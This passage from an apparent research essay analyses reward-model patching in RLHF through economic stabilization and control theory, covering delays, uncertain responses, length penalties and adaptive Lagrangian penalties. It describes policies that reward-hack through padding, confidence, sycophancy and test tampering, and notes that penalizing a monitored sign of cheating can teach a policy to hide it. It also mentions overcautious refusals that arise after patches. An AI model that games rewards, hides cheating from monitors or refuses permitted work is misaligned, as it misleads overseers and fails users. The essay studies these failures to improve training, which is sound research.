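A correction can also add variation when the readings are accurate but out of date. Milton Friedman raised this objection to government attempts to smooth out booms and recessions. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) recounts his 1953 essay, which argued that a correction must match the disturbance in timing and size, and might otherwise destabilize the economy.

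The variance of a sum makes this condition exact. Let the exploitation that would occur without patches have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the effect of the patches have standard deviation $s\sigma$. If the correlation between the two is $\rho$, the variance of the result is

$$\sigma^2\,(1 + s^2 + 2\rho s)$$

The patches reduce variance only if their strength $s$ is less than $-2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so full-strength patches ($s = 1$) reduce it only if $\rho$ is below −0.5. The best strength is $s = -\rho$, which leaves a share $1 - \rho^2$ of the original variance. With a correlation of −0.6, full-strength patches leave 0.8 of the variance and patches of strength 0.6 leave 0.64. With a correlation of −0.4, full-strength patches raise the variance to 1.2 times its original level, while patches of strength 0.4 reduce it to 0.84 times that level.

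Delay weakens the correlation because the problem changes while developers work on it. Okun (1972), in *Fiscal-Monetary Activism*, quotes Friedman's list of three lags: between the need for action and the recognition of that need, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. In reward patching, the first lag is discovery delay and the other two make up repair delay.

Suppose the pull toward length varies from round to round, and on average 80% of any departure from its mean remains in the next round. A patch that exactly offsets an old departure then has a correlation of −0.8 with the current departure if the reading is one round old, −0.64 if it is two rounds old, and so on. A reading's age in the table runs up to the round in which the patch takes effect, so the age equals $d + 1$ in the earlier notation.

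| Age of reading | Correlation | Variance left at full strength | Best strength | Variance left at best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 2 rounds | −0.64 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 3 rounds | −0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| 4 rounds | −0.41 | 1.18 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

By the fourth round, developers who correct in full would do better to leave the reward alone. The example is stable, because each patch offsets one old departure and then lapses. The patches add variance only because the problem they correct has partly gone away.

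Whenever the correlation is negative, some correction will help, so the formula is not a reason to give up on corrections. Friedman's case for growing the money supply at a fixed rate also relied on doubts about how well policymakers understood the economy and whether they could resist political pressure. The formula also does not cover a constant surplus. If every model writes 100 words too many, a fixed penalty can lower the average without adding variation.

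It is also hard to apply, because $\rho$ depends on what would have happened without the corrections. Economists have tried to simulate this, with mixed results. Bordo and Schwartz report that most studies of the United States from the Second World War to the mid-1960s found that active policy did better than a fixed growth rule. They also cite a later study of nine countries, which found that a fixed rule would have made growth considerably steadier from the late 1960s to the late 1970s. Developers could find out more directly by continuing to train a copy of the policy on the unpatched reward, if they can afford the second run.

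### Not knowing what a patch will do

Suppose now that the reading is accurate and current, but the developers are unsure how strongly the policy will respond. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, analysed this problem for economic policy. Let the surplus be $D$ and the size of the patch $P$. Each unit of patch removes an uncertain amount with mean $a$ and variance $s^2$ (here $s$ is the standard deviation of the response, no longer the relative size of the patches). If the response is independent of other influences on length, the part of the expected squared error that depends on $P$ is

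$$(D - aP)^2 + s^2P^2$$

The first term falls as the patch approaches full strength, while the second grows with every increase in the patch. The sum is smallest at $P = aD/(a^2 + s^2)$, which on average closes a share

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+s^2}$$

of the gap. With $a = 1$ and $s = 0.5$ the share is 0.8. For a surplus of 100 words, the developers should therefore order a cut of 80, which leaves 20 surplus words on average with a standard deviation of 40. A cut of 100 would leave no surplus on average but a standard deviation of 50. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) falls only from 50 to 45 words, so moderate uncertainty justifies only a little caution. Okun draws the same conclusion for economic policy, where he expects the best response usually to close most of the gap.

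The best patch gets smaller as the response to it becomes more uncertain. If the standard deviation of the response equals its mean, the best patch closes half the gap, and a full-strength patch has the same expected squared error as doing nothing. If the standard deviation is twice the mean, the best patch closes a fifth of the gap, and a full-strength patch has four times the expected squared error of doing nothing. Developers could estimate the ratio of standard deviation to mean by recording the predicted and actual effect of each patch, although auditing a patch to a trained reward model is difficult. The first patch of a new kind has no such record. Central banks have been in a similar position with new tools for protecting the financial system. *Macroprudential policy under uncertainty* notes that nobody had used two of these tools before and that their objective, financial stability,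 cannot be observed directly.

Okun shows that if developers are instead unsure only about the size of the surplus, and losses are squared-error, they should act on their best estimate as though it were certain. This is consistent with the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2005), which gives noisy data as a reason to respond less strongly, because a raw reading is not a best estimate. Suppose past surpluses have varied around zero with a standard deviation of 50 words, the reading error also has a standard deviation of 50, both are roughly normal, and today's reading is 100. The best estimate is then 50. Developers who know exactly what their patch will do should remove all 50, which is a gain of 0.5 on the reading. If they are unsure of the patch's effect and Brainard's factor is 0.8, they should order a cut of 40, a gain of 0.4.

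Using several tools can allow a stronger total correction. Okun notes that two smaller moves in the same direction carry less risk than one large move, provided their errors are not strongly correlated. If the developers split the work equally between a length penalty and new comparisons, each with a mean effect of 1 and an independent standard deviation of 0.5, the best combined patch closes 89% of the gap, compared with 80% for one tool. However, running several corrections with different and changing delays lowers the highest gain at which stability is guaranteed. The benefit also disappears if both repairs rest on the same mistaken diagnosis.

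Brainard's caution means staying near the setting whose effects are best known, which Okun notes need not be the most recent one. If developers have long experience with an earlier reward and almost none with the current one, the cautious patch may be a large step back toward the earlier reward.

### Doubts that favour a stronger patch

In Brainard's problem, the uncertainty multiplies the size of the correction. If it instead multiplies the error that remains after the correction, it can call for a larger correction. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to work by Craine in 1979 and cites three later papers that confirmed it in more complex models. In one of them, *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002), Söderström found that a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more aggressively, because this reduces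 uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the model's other parameters still called for a weaker response.

Suppose answers are 100 words too long, and the harm in each of the next two rounds is the square of the surplus. Before the first round, developers apply a patch that cuts exactly the number of words they choose, but its side effects add harm equal to twice the square of the cut. If the remaining surplus stays the same in the second round, a cut of 50 words minimizes total harm. If the remaining surplus is instead equally likely to vanish or double in the second round, its average size is unchanged but its average square doubles, so the best cut rises to 60 words.

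Some reward exploits probably grow at uncertain rates. A policy that almost never tampers with tests is almost never rewarded for it, but each success makes another attempt more likely, so early growth may be roughly proportional to how common the behaviour already is. Two teams that see the same low rate of tampering could see very different rates ten rounds later. This is a reason to stop such an exploit early, even if the fix has some side effects. The reason is weaker for padding that has already levelled off.

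The exception also depends on what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. *Optimal discretionary policy and uncertainty about inflation persistence*, which uses a model estimated for the euro area, finds that a more aggressive response may be best under some central-bank objectives but not all. In the example above, the exception arises only if the patch has a drawback. Otherwise, the developers would remove all 100 words whatever they believed about persistence.

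Another reason to use a stronger patch is that developers learn more from it about how the policy responds. Okun cites Edward Prescott's work on this effect, which favours larger moves than Brainard's rule allows, though typically smaller ones than would be justified under certainty. *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate* reaches a similar result in a model where the central bank learns as it goes. The best monetary policy in that model balances caution against experiment and is usually, but not always, more gradual than one that ignores the uncertainty. Developers can often get the same information by testing a strong patch on a copy of the policy that no user will see.

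The possibility of irreversible harm can outweigh all of this. In the earlier example, the surplus was 100 words and the patch had a mean effect of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the patch is equally likely to remove half or one and a half times what the developers order, Brainard's cut of 80 words leaves the answers either 60 words too long or 20 too short. A cut of 100 leaves them either 50 words too long or 50 too short, and its mean squared error is higher (2,500 against 2,000).

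If a surplus that stays above 50 words also causes a permanent loss, the smaller cut incurs that loss half the time and the larger cut never does. The larger cut is then better whenever the loss exceeds 1,000 on the same scale, which is no more than the harm of a 32-word surplus. Padding seldom does permanent damage, but a coding model that deletes files to pass a test might. If the permanent loss instead came from cutting too much, for example because the patch erased a skill that retraining could not restore, the same calculation would favour a weaker patch than Brainard's.

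## What a patch does to the trained model

So far, we have treated the response to a patch as something developers have to estimate. For a simple enough policy, they can calculate it and see what the correction gain depends on.

### From a penalty to a shorter answer

Suppose the length of the reference model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The reward model's score rises by $g$ for each extra unit of length, and developers subtract a penalty of $c$ per unit. By the earlier formula, the fully optimized policy produces an answer of length $\phi$ with a probability proportional to

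$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\phi-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{(g-c)\,\phi}{\beta}\right)$$

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and the mean

$$\mu + \frac{(g-c)\,\sigma^2}{\beta}$$

Suppose we measure length in units of 50 words, and the reference model's answers average 260 words with a standard deviation of 100 words, or 2 units, so $\sigma^2 = 4$. With $g = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and no patch, training adds 2 units and raises the average to 360 words. Some of the extra length is useful explanation, so we assume length has a true value of 0.2 per unit. Training on the true reward would have added 0.8 units, so the intended average is 300 words.

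The excess before the patch is 1.2 units, or 60 words, and a penalty of $c = 0.3$ removes it exactly. A penalty of 0.5 takes length out of the reward altogether. This also cancels the part of the slope that reflected real value, so the average returns to 260 words, a shortfall of 0.8 units, or 40 words.

A penalty of $c$ always removes $c\sigma^2/\beta$ units, so it removes more when $\beta$ is small. The penalty of 0.5 removes 100 words at $\beta = 1$ and 200 words at $\beta = 0.5$. A penalty also removes more when the feature varies a lot among the reference model's answers. If those answers were all about 260 words long, training would have few shorter ones to favour.

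Developers rarely know the slopes, and are more likely to set the penalty in proportion to the surplus they see. If they charge $h$ per unit for each unit of surplus, the gain is

$$k = \frac{h\,\sigma^2}{\beta}$$

With $h = 0.25$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, the gain is 1 at $\beta = 1$ and 2 at $\beta = 0.5$. A team that halves $\beta$ but keeps its old rule for sizing penalties doubles its gain, possibly without noticing. Even with no delay, a gain of 2 is at the stability limit.

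### The scale of the reward

Doubling every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but has the same effect on the optimized policy as halving beta. Whether a penalty of 0.3 is large or small therefore depends on the scale of the rest of the reward, which many setups change during training. One common method, reward whitening, divides each batch of scores by its standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues note that this multiplies the effective beta by that standard deviation.

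When scores are whitened, patching one exploit can strengthen the pull toward other features. Suppose the score depends equally on length and on how confident an answer sounds, and the two are uncorrelated. Removing length shrinks the standard deviation of the score by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Whitening then scales up the remaining score, so the pull toward confidence rises by 41%. Without whitening, it would have stayed the same.

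Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, this discards the absolute scale of the reward and amplifies groups in which the rewards hardly differ. If all the answers in a group are equally good, only the length penalty separates them, and their normalized rewards are the same whatever its size, so even a tiny penalty exerts full pressure and raising it has no further effect.

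When answers do differ in correctness, the size of the penalty matters, and the penalty can lead training to discourage a correct answer. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six answers, three of them correct. Before the penalty, each correct answer has a normalized reward of 1. The penalty lowers the raw rewards of the correct answers to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong ones stay at 0. The longest correct answer, at 0.2, is now below the group average, so its normalized reward is −0.17 and training makes it less likely.

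*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a worse failure called reward collapse, in which a length penalty under GRPO leads to a sudden, severe drop in both length and accuracy. No single value of $k$ can describe such a drop.

### Success, substitution and overcorrection

A patch can also change features other than length. Lamparth and colleagues classify patches by comparing two fully optimized policies, one trained on the reward before the patch and one on the reward after it. They check whether the true reward went up or down and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed. They call a feature spurious if the average true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

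| True reward | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In this narrower sense, a patch that turns answers 60 words too long into answers 40 words too short is not an overcorrection if the shortfall does less harm than the excess did. The same patching method can also fall in different cells depending on whose judgements the developers used to estimate the bias, for example those of human raters or an AI judge.

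Other features move because they are correlated with the target. With several normally distributed features, a penalty of $c$ on length changes the mean of another feature by

$$-\frac{c}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(\text{length},\ \text{other feature})$$

where the covariance is the one among the reference model's answers. If its shorter answers tend to sound more confident, the covariance is negative and a length penalty raises confidence. If its longer answers tend to be more accurate, the same penalty lowers accuracy.

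There is reasonable evidence for such correlations. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues in which reward models scored an otherwise identical answer higher when it stated higher confidence. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and a reward model that favors confidence does little to offset that penalty.

A length penalty may also favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be at fault. Replies that an AI judge labelled as endorsing the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. However, when the same models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, it had no reliable link with length. The data are also observational, so they show only that a length penalty could favour flattery.

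### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in actual training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward was the score from a frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran four random seeds at each penalty, each for 600 steps with beta set to 0.02.

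They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state how confident it was. The "discrimination" column gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Penalty | Length (tokens) | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence | Discrimination | MMLU accuracy |
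|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 204 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

At the heaviest penalty, the policy was wrong much more often and slightly more confident. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the untrained model, so the penalty caused the damage, not ordinary RLHF. MMLU accuracy held steady, which is evidence against a general loss of ability. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy dropped its answer when a user pushed back, did not change significantly.

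Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. The result is certainly harmful, but the evidence for substitution is weaker. They did not directly test whether the trained policies were gaining more reward from confidence. They also did not count refusals, though they argue that refusals are unlikely to explain the result. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so something other than a shift toward confidence may have caused much of the harm. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one training set.

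It is also unclear whether there was much to repair. Training without the penalty had added only 12 tokens to the untrained model's average, without reducing accuracy, while the penalty of 8 removed 34 tokens. If the untrained average of 192 tokens were the right length, which nobody has established, the gain would have been about 2.8, and the experiment would show a patch that was far too large as well as a substitution.

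Two other findings make the substitution reading more plausible. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit of the same reward model, which found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate attributes that an AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details, so a policy denied one source of unearned reward would have others available. They also cite Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of length penalty to three other models. Performance still declined late in training, and the remaining exploit appeared to be overly cautious refusals. That evidence consists of examples, with no measured comparison against an unpenalized policy.

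The experiment also tests the formula. If answers to a given prompt had a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the formula would predict that a penalty of 4 per 100 tokens shortens them by 5,000 tokens. The observed cut was 16 tokens. GRPO's rescaling accounts for some of the gap, and the policy was presumably still far from the optimum after 600 steps. The formula therefore predicts whether a change in beta or variance raises or lowers the gain, but not how large the gain is. The measured response was close to proportional, with the first 4 points of penalty cutting 16 tokens and the next 4 cutting 18.

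### Why a fixed test set can miss the damage

Retraining is expensive, so developers often check a patched reward model on a fixed collection of answers, called an audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from an audit set can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the set includes the true reward of every answer.

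The proof uses three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and accuracy. The reward model's score is their sum, only accuracy has true value, and the patch removes length from the score. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit set. Four policies are then trained on the same patched reward, each from a different reference model. The reference models' answers differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. The table shows the results for $\beta = 1$. The row for harmful substitution uses a correlation of 0.2 between length and accuracy, but the proof allows any small positive value.

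| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the patch and the audit set are identical in every row, so every audit score is identical too.

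The theorem shows that an audit can mislead, but not how often it does. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policies performed after reinforcement learning, so an audit score is informative but far from decisive. The proof also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the reference model. If developers sample them from the reference model and know beta, they can weight each answer by exp(score/beta) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the reference model almost never writes.

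Developers can tell the outcomes apart by testing the policies before and after the patch, provided they measure the true reward and every other spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues also prove this, though it follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. They advise optimizing at least two different reference models against the patched reward and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. A short training run is enough, as is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many answers and the reward model picks one.

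Two published length corrections were re-tested on five reward models, using best-of-N selection with 64 answers per prompt. One correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

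For example, suppose scores rise by 0.5 per unit of length across the whole collection, but by only 0.1 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the overall rise occurs because some prompts call for answers that are both long and high-scoring. Subtracting 0.5 per unit of length makes the pooled slope zero and the slope within each prompt −0.4. The length bias then appears fixed in the audit, but selection now favours answers that are too short.

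The effect on quality was mixed. In head-to-head comparisons adjusted for length, answers chosen with Huang and colleagues' correction beat those chosen without it in about 51.2% of cases for one reward model and 48.2% for another; the other three fell in between. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model and changed by less than a point for the other four. The second correction, Fein and colleagues' edit to the reward model's internal activations, moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate for four. The win rate for the fifth fell to 46.2%, so bringing the targeted bias close to zero did not always improve answers.

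Neither re-test measured confidence or sycophancy, so the failures could be overcorrection or substitution. Missing measurements are common in the literature. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, counting the survey's own re-tests of the two length corrections. Another twelve reported that the trained policy improved, but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in true reward for a trained policy. Many of these methods may work well, but their published evidence is not enough to show it.

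### Whether a weaker patch would help

In control theory, the usual remedy for a correction that goes too far is to lower the gain. This works when delay causes the overshoot. Whether it works for overcorrection in the trained model depends on the cause. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes. The patch may push in the right direction but too hard, or it may remove something that contributed to quality.

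One proposed test for why a patch failed is to apply it at several fractions of its full strength and train a policy at each. If any fraction gives a higher true reward than no patch, the full patch was too strong. If none does, the patch was aimed at the wrong thing.

In the earlier example, suppose quality falls off equally on either side of 300 words, and developers apply a penalty of 0.7. The average length drops from 360 words to 220, which is worse because answers are now 80 words too short instead of 60 too long. At half strength the average is 290 words, so a weaker patch solves the problem. Now suppose instead that longer answers tend to be more accurate, and accuracy is all that matters. In the linear model, a patch that reduces true reward by 0.25 at full strength still reduces it by 0.125 at half strength and 0.025 at a tenth, so it is best not to apply the patch at all.

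The two causes are not as separate as the test implies. If the true slope in the length example were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the unpatched answers would be 40 words too long, and removing length from the reward completely would leave them 60 words too short. Half strength would leave them only 10 words too short, so the test would indicate excess scale, even though the harm came from removing the useful part of length. The test does show whether a weaker patch would be worth having, which is probably what developers most want to know.

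Lamparth and colleagues did not run this check on the corrections they re-tested, but their results hint at both patterns. For the Skywork reward model from the GRPO experiment, Huang and colleagues' correction moved the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from +0.134 to −0.065, so some intermediate strength must bring it to zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, another reward model, already penalized length slightly, and the same correction moved its correlation from −0.061 to −0.099. For that model, a weaker correction would presumably just have done less harm.

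Even gentle patches, as they accumulate, bring the model to a wrongly chosen target, as with the developers who aimed for 250 words instead of 300. This is a realistic worry. Lamparth and colleagues cite results from Bu and colleagues on two ways of reducing length bias, which were to balance the lengths in the training data and to give the reward model a separate output for length. Both weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

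Lowering the gain does not fix substitution either, at least in the linear model. A penalty of $c$ changes length by $-c\sigma^2/\beta$ and confidence by $-c\,\text{Cov}/\beta$. The ratio of these changes does not depend on $c$, so a patch half as strong has half the benefit and half the side effect, and ten small patches cause the same drift as one patch of their combined size. A weak patch is better only if small amounts of drift do disproportionately little harm. The GRPO experiment gives slight support for this. Compared with a penalty of 8, a penalty of 4 produced almost half of the shortening with about a quarter of the loss in accuracy. But with four seeds, the 95% interval for accuracy ran from 0.47 to 0.57 at a penalty of 4, which includes no loss, and from 0.29 to 0.52 at a penalty of 8.

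Raising beta weakens the pull toward every feature at once, including those nobody measures. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised it from 0.01 to 0.1 while training a small model, Gemma2-2B. The reward model's scores fell, but an AI judge preferred the resulting answers more often. Capping the reward had a similar effect. By contrast, ODIN, which trains the reward model to separate length from quality and then uses only the quality score, did not prevent the exploit. The score kept rising while the judge's preference declined. Substitution would produce this pattern, although Fu and colleagues did not identify which feature the policy had moved to. As before, the drawback is that a higher beta holds back useful changes too.

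The more direct remedy is to correct both features together. Suppose length and confidence each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.5. A penalty on length alone that cuts length by one unit also raises confidence by half a unit. If developers make the length penalty a third heavier and add a confidence penalty half as large as the new length penalty, length still falls by one unit and confidence doesn't change.

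This requires developers to know the correlation and to have thought of measuring confidence. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who passes such a test claim only that no substitution occurred among the features they measured. The measurements can also become unreliable once they affect the reward, because penalizing a monitored sign of cheating can teach a policy to hide the sign and keep cheating.

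## Experiments with repeated correction

Lamparth and colleagues set each length penalty once and did not adjust it, so their experiment cannot show what happens when developers measure the result and correct again. Other experiments repeat the correction many times, but most involve simulated robots or the mechanics of neural-network training, and few involve a reward model.

### Steps based on old gradients

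The closest match to the delay equation comes from ordinary neural-network training. A computer calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change the network's weights to reduce its error, and adjusts them slightly in that direction. To speed this up, engineers can spread the network's layers over many chips and pass data along them as on an assembly line. The weights then change while each gradient is still being calculated, so every step applies a correction meant for an older version of the network.

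Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, start with a single weight. If $x$ is its distance from the best value and the error is $\kappa x^2/2$, the gradient is $\kappa x$. A step of size $\alpha$ that uses the gradient from $\tau$ steps ago gives

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - \alpha\kappa\,x(t-\tau) + \text{noise}$$

This is the patching equation with a gain of $\alpha\kappa$, a delay of $\tau$, and random noise in place of exploit pressure. The limit they prove for this gain is the stability limit derived earlier, which allows a delay of at most seven steps at a gain of 0.2. In their simulation at that gain, a delay of ten steps made the weight diverge quickly.

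Yang and colleagues then varied the step size and the delay in a regression with 12 weights, run for a million steps. The largest usable step size was inversely proportional to the delay, as the formula predicts for long delays. The regression has 12 gains, one for each direction in which the error curves, and the steepest direction limits the step size for all of them. If the same is true of reward patches, a team that uses one rule to size patches for several behaviours must choose a rule that is safe for the most responsive behaviour.

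The results were less tidy for larger networks. The gradient calculation runs forward and then backward through the network, and the two passes can use weights of different ages. In ResNet50, an image classifier, this mismatch did more damage than the delay itself. The network diverged at its usual step size when the forward pass used old weights and the backward pass used current ones. When both passes used the same old weights, it reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.0% without delay.

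Delay alone ruined the training of a translation model. With consistently old weights, the model scored 0 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 34.5 without delay. Yang and colleagues raised the score to 34.1 by making smaller corrections early in training, dividing the step size by the delay and then gradually restoring it. This took about twice as many passes through the data as training without delay.

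These results are good evidence for the delay equation in a loop where a computer applies a correction of known size after a known delay, but developers who patch a reward usually know neither the size nor the delay.

### Penalties that adjust themselves

Constrained reinforcement learning comes closer to patching because the correction is a penalty in the reward. A designer might want a robot to reach as many goals as possible while keeping its contact with hazards, the cost, below a limit. The usual approach, called the Lagrangian method, subtracts a penalty for the cost and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. If $C(t)$ is the cost in round $t$, $L$ the limit and $w(t)$ the weight, the update is

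$$w(t+1) = \max\big(0,\; w(t) + K_I\,[C(t) - L]\big)$$

The learning rate $K_I$ sets how fast the penalty weight grows. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this rule as integral control, since the weight adds up past violations. The weight keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks when the cost has fallen back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) after the cost peaked. The penalty is therefore heaviest when the policy no longer needs correcting, and it pushes the cost well below the limit.

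Stooke and colleagues saw this lag in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks, where the cost and the penalty for a four-legged robot cycled throughout training. The lag arises even when every measurement is current, because the penalty accumulates and the policy responds to it gradually.

They then raised $K_I$ over a wide range. The swings in cost became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared, although someone who knew only the delay equation might expect them to get worse. The reward the robot earned (its return) also fell. At $K_I = 0.1$ the weight jumped between extremes. Because their training procedure divides the objective by $1 + w$, a policy under a very heavy penalty learns almost nothing except how to avoid hazards, and a policy under no penalty ignores them. The swings had moved from the cost to the penalty, so a team that monitors only the cost would miss them.

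A proportional term worked better. It adds a multiple of the current violation to the accumulated penalty, so part of the penalty drops as soon as the cost starts to fall. With this term, most oscillations shrank to noise level for any $K_I$ above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high as long as $K_I$ was below 0.1. The pattern was similar in four tasks. A third term, which reacts to increases in cost before they reach the limit, removed the remaining overshoot in one of the harder tasks.

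### Why a faster penalty can mean smaller swings

Stooke and colleagues build on an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988, which treats the penalty loop as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring. A simplified version for answer length helps to explain their result. Suppose answers are growing by 20 words a round when they pass the intended length. Let $x$ be the surplus and $w$ the penalty's effect in words per round, and suppose a weak pull toward the reference model slows the growth by 0.1 words per round for each surplus word. Then

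$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 20 - 0.1x - w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = Kx$$

A proportional term of strength $P$ subtracts a further $Px$ from the first equation. The first three columns of results below assume no delay. The penalty uses a measurement of $x$, and the last column gives the longest delay in that measurement at which the swings still die out.

| $K$ | $P$ | Largest surplus (words) | Deficit that follows (words) | Rounds per cycle | Longest stable delay (rounds) |
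|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 109 | 18 | 73 | 11.5 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 71 | 32 | 32 | 2.6 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 42 | 28 | 16 | 0.6 |
| 0.04 | 0.3 | 37 | 0 | no cycle | 4.8 |

A faster penalty limits the surplus because it catches up with the growth sooner. As the penalty gets faster, the deficit first grows and then shrinks, and the longest stable delay falls from 11.5 rounds to less than one. Adding the proportional term gives the smallest surplus in the table and no deficit, and correction stays stable at a longer delay than with the same penalty alone.

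The Safety Gym result therefore shows that a higher gain does not always cause more oscillation. It does not show whether delay limits the gain, because Stooke and colleagues updated the penalty after every round from the newest data. The simplified equations leave out noise, so they do not explain the lower returns at high $K_I$. Noisy cost readings are a likely cause of the penalty's erratic jumps, as in the funnel experiment.

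Earlier proofs that the Lagrangian method converges assumed that the penalty changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that a penalty that slow may allow many violations before it takes full effect.

The scale of the reward also mattered in these experiments, as it does for length penalties. Multiplying every reward by ten had the same effect on learning as dividing the controller's settings by ten. Rescaling the penalty's gradient to match the size of the reward's gradient made learning almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

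### Penalties that overshoot

A penalty that overshoots can take much longer to ease than it took to build up. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated car to follow another car closely while staying at least 2 metres behind it. The policy had to keep this distance throughout a 40-step drive with 99.9% probability.

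If the policy manages this only half the time, each round adds 0.499 to the accumulated violation. A perfectly safe policy exceeds the requirement by only 0.001, so the total falls by that much each round, and undoing one bad round takes 499 perfect ones. When Peng and colleagues started training from unsafe policies, the penalty quickly made the car completely safe but then kept it overly cautious, with poor rewards.

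To fix this, they stopped adding to the accumulated violation whenever the current violation exceeded 0.2, and added only 30% of the current violation when it was between 0.05 and 0.2. A proportional term handled large violations in the meantime. This combination met both the 99.9% requirement and a looser 90% requirement without regular cycles. It also earned more reward than an accumulating penalty alone, which roughly met both requirements but cycled under the 90% one.

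Peng and colleagues also tried penalties that depended only on the current violation. A light penalty left the car too close too often, while a heavy one oscillated and still missed both requirements. This fits the earlier result for penalties that do not accumulate.

The same asymmetry could affect exploits whose intended rate is close to zero. Suppose developers tolerate test tampering in 0.1% of coding tasks, and each round they raise or lower a penalty in proportion to how far the rate is above or below that limit. After one round with tampering at 5%, the penalty would take 49 rounds without any tampering to return to its earlier level. During that time, the policy might refuse to edit test files even when a user asks it to. This example extrapolates from a simulated car, but the arithmetic applies to any accumulating penalty with a limit close to the lowest possible value.

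Peng and colleagues attribute the regular cycles to the delay between optimizing the policy and adjusting the penalty. They did not vary that delay, and the table above shows that cycles can occur without it, so their experiment cannot show whether the cycles came from the delay or from the policy responding gradually.

Adding proportional and derivative terms does not always stop the oscillations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* that the oscillations persisted in a system that learned partly from stored experience. They replaced the running total of violations with a weighted average in which old violations fade. This prevents one bad period from dominating the penalty for long, but a persistent pull toward violations would leave a lasting offset because the penalty no longer fully accumulates. Learning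 from stored experience is a form of delay, which might explain the oscillations, but Zhang and colleagues attribute them to inaccurate cost estimates and do not separate the two causes.

### Adaptive penalties in language models

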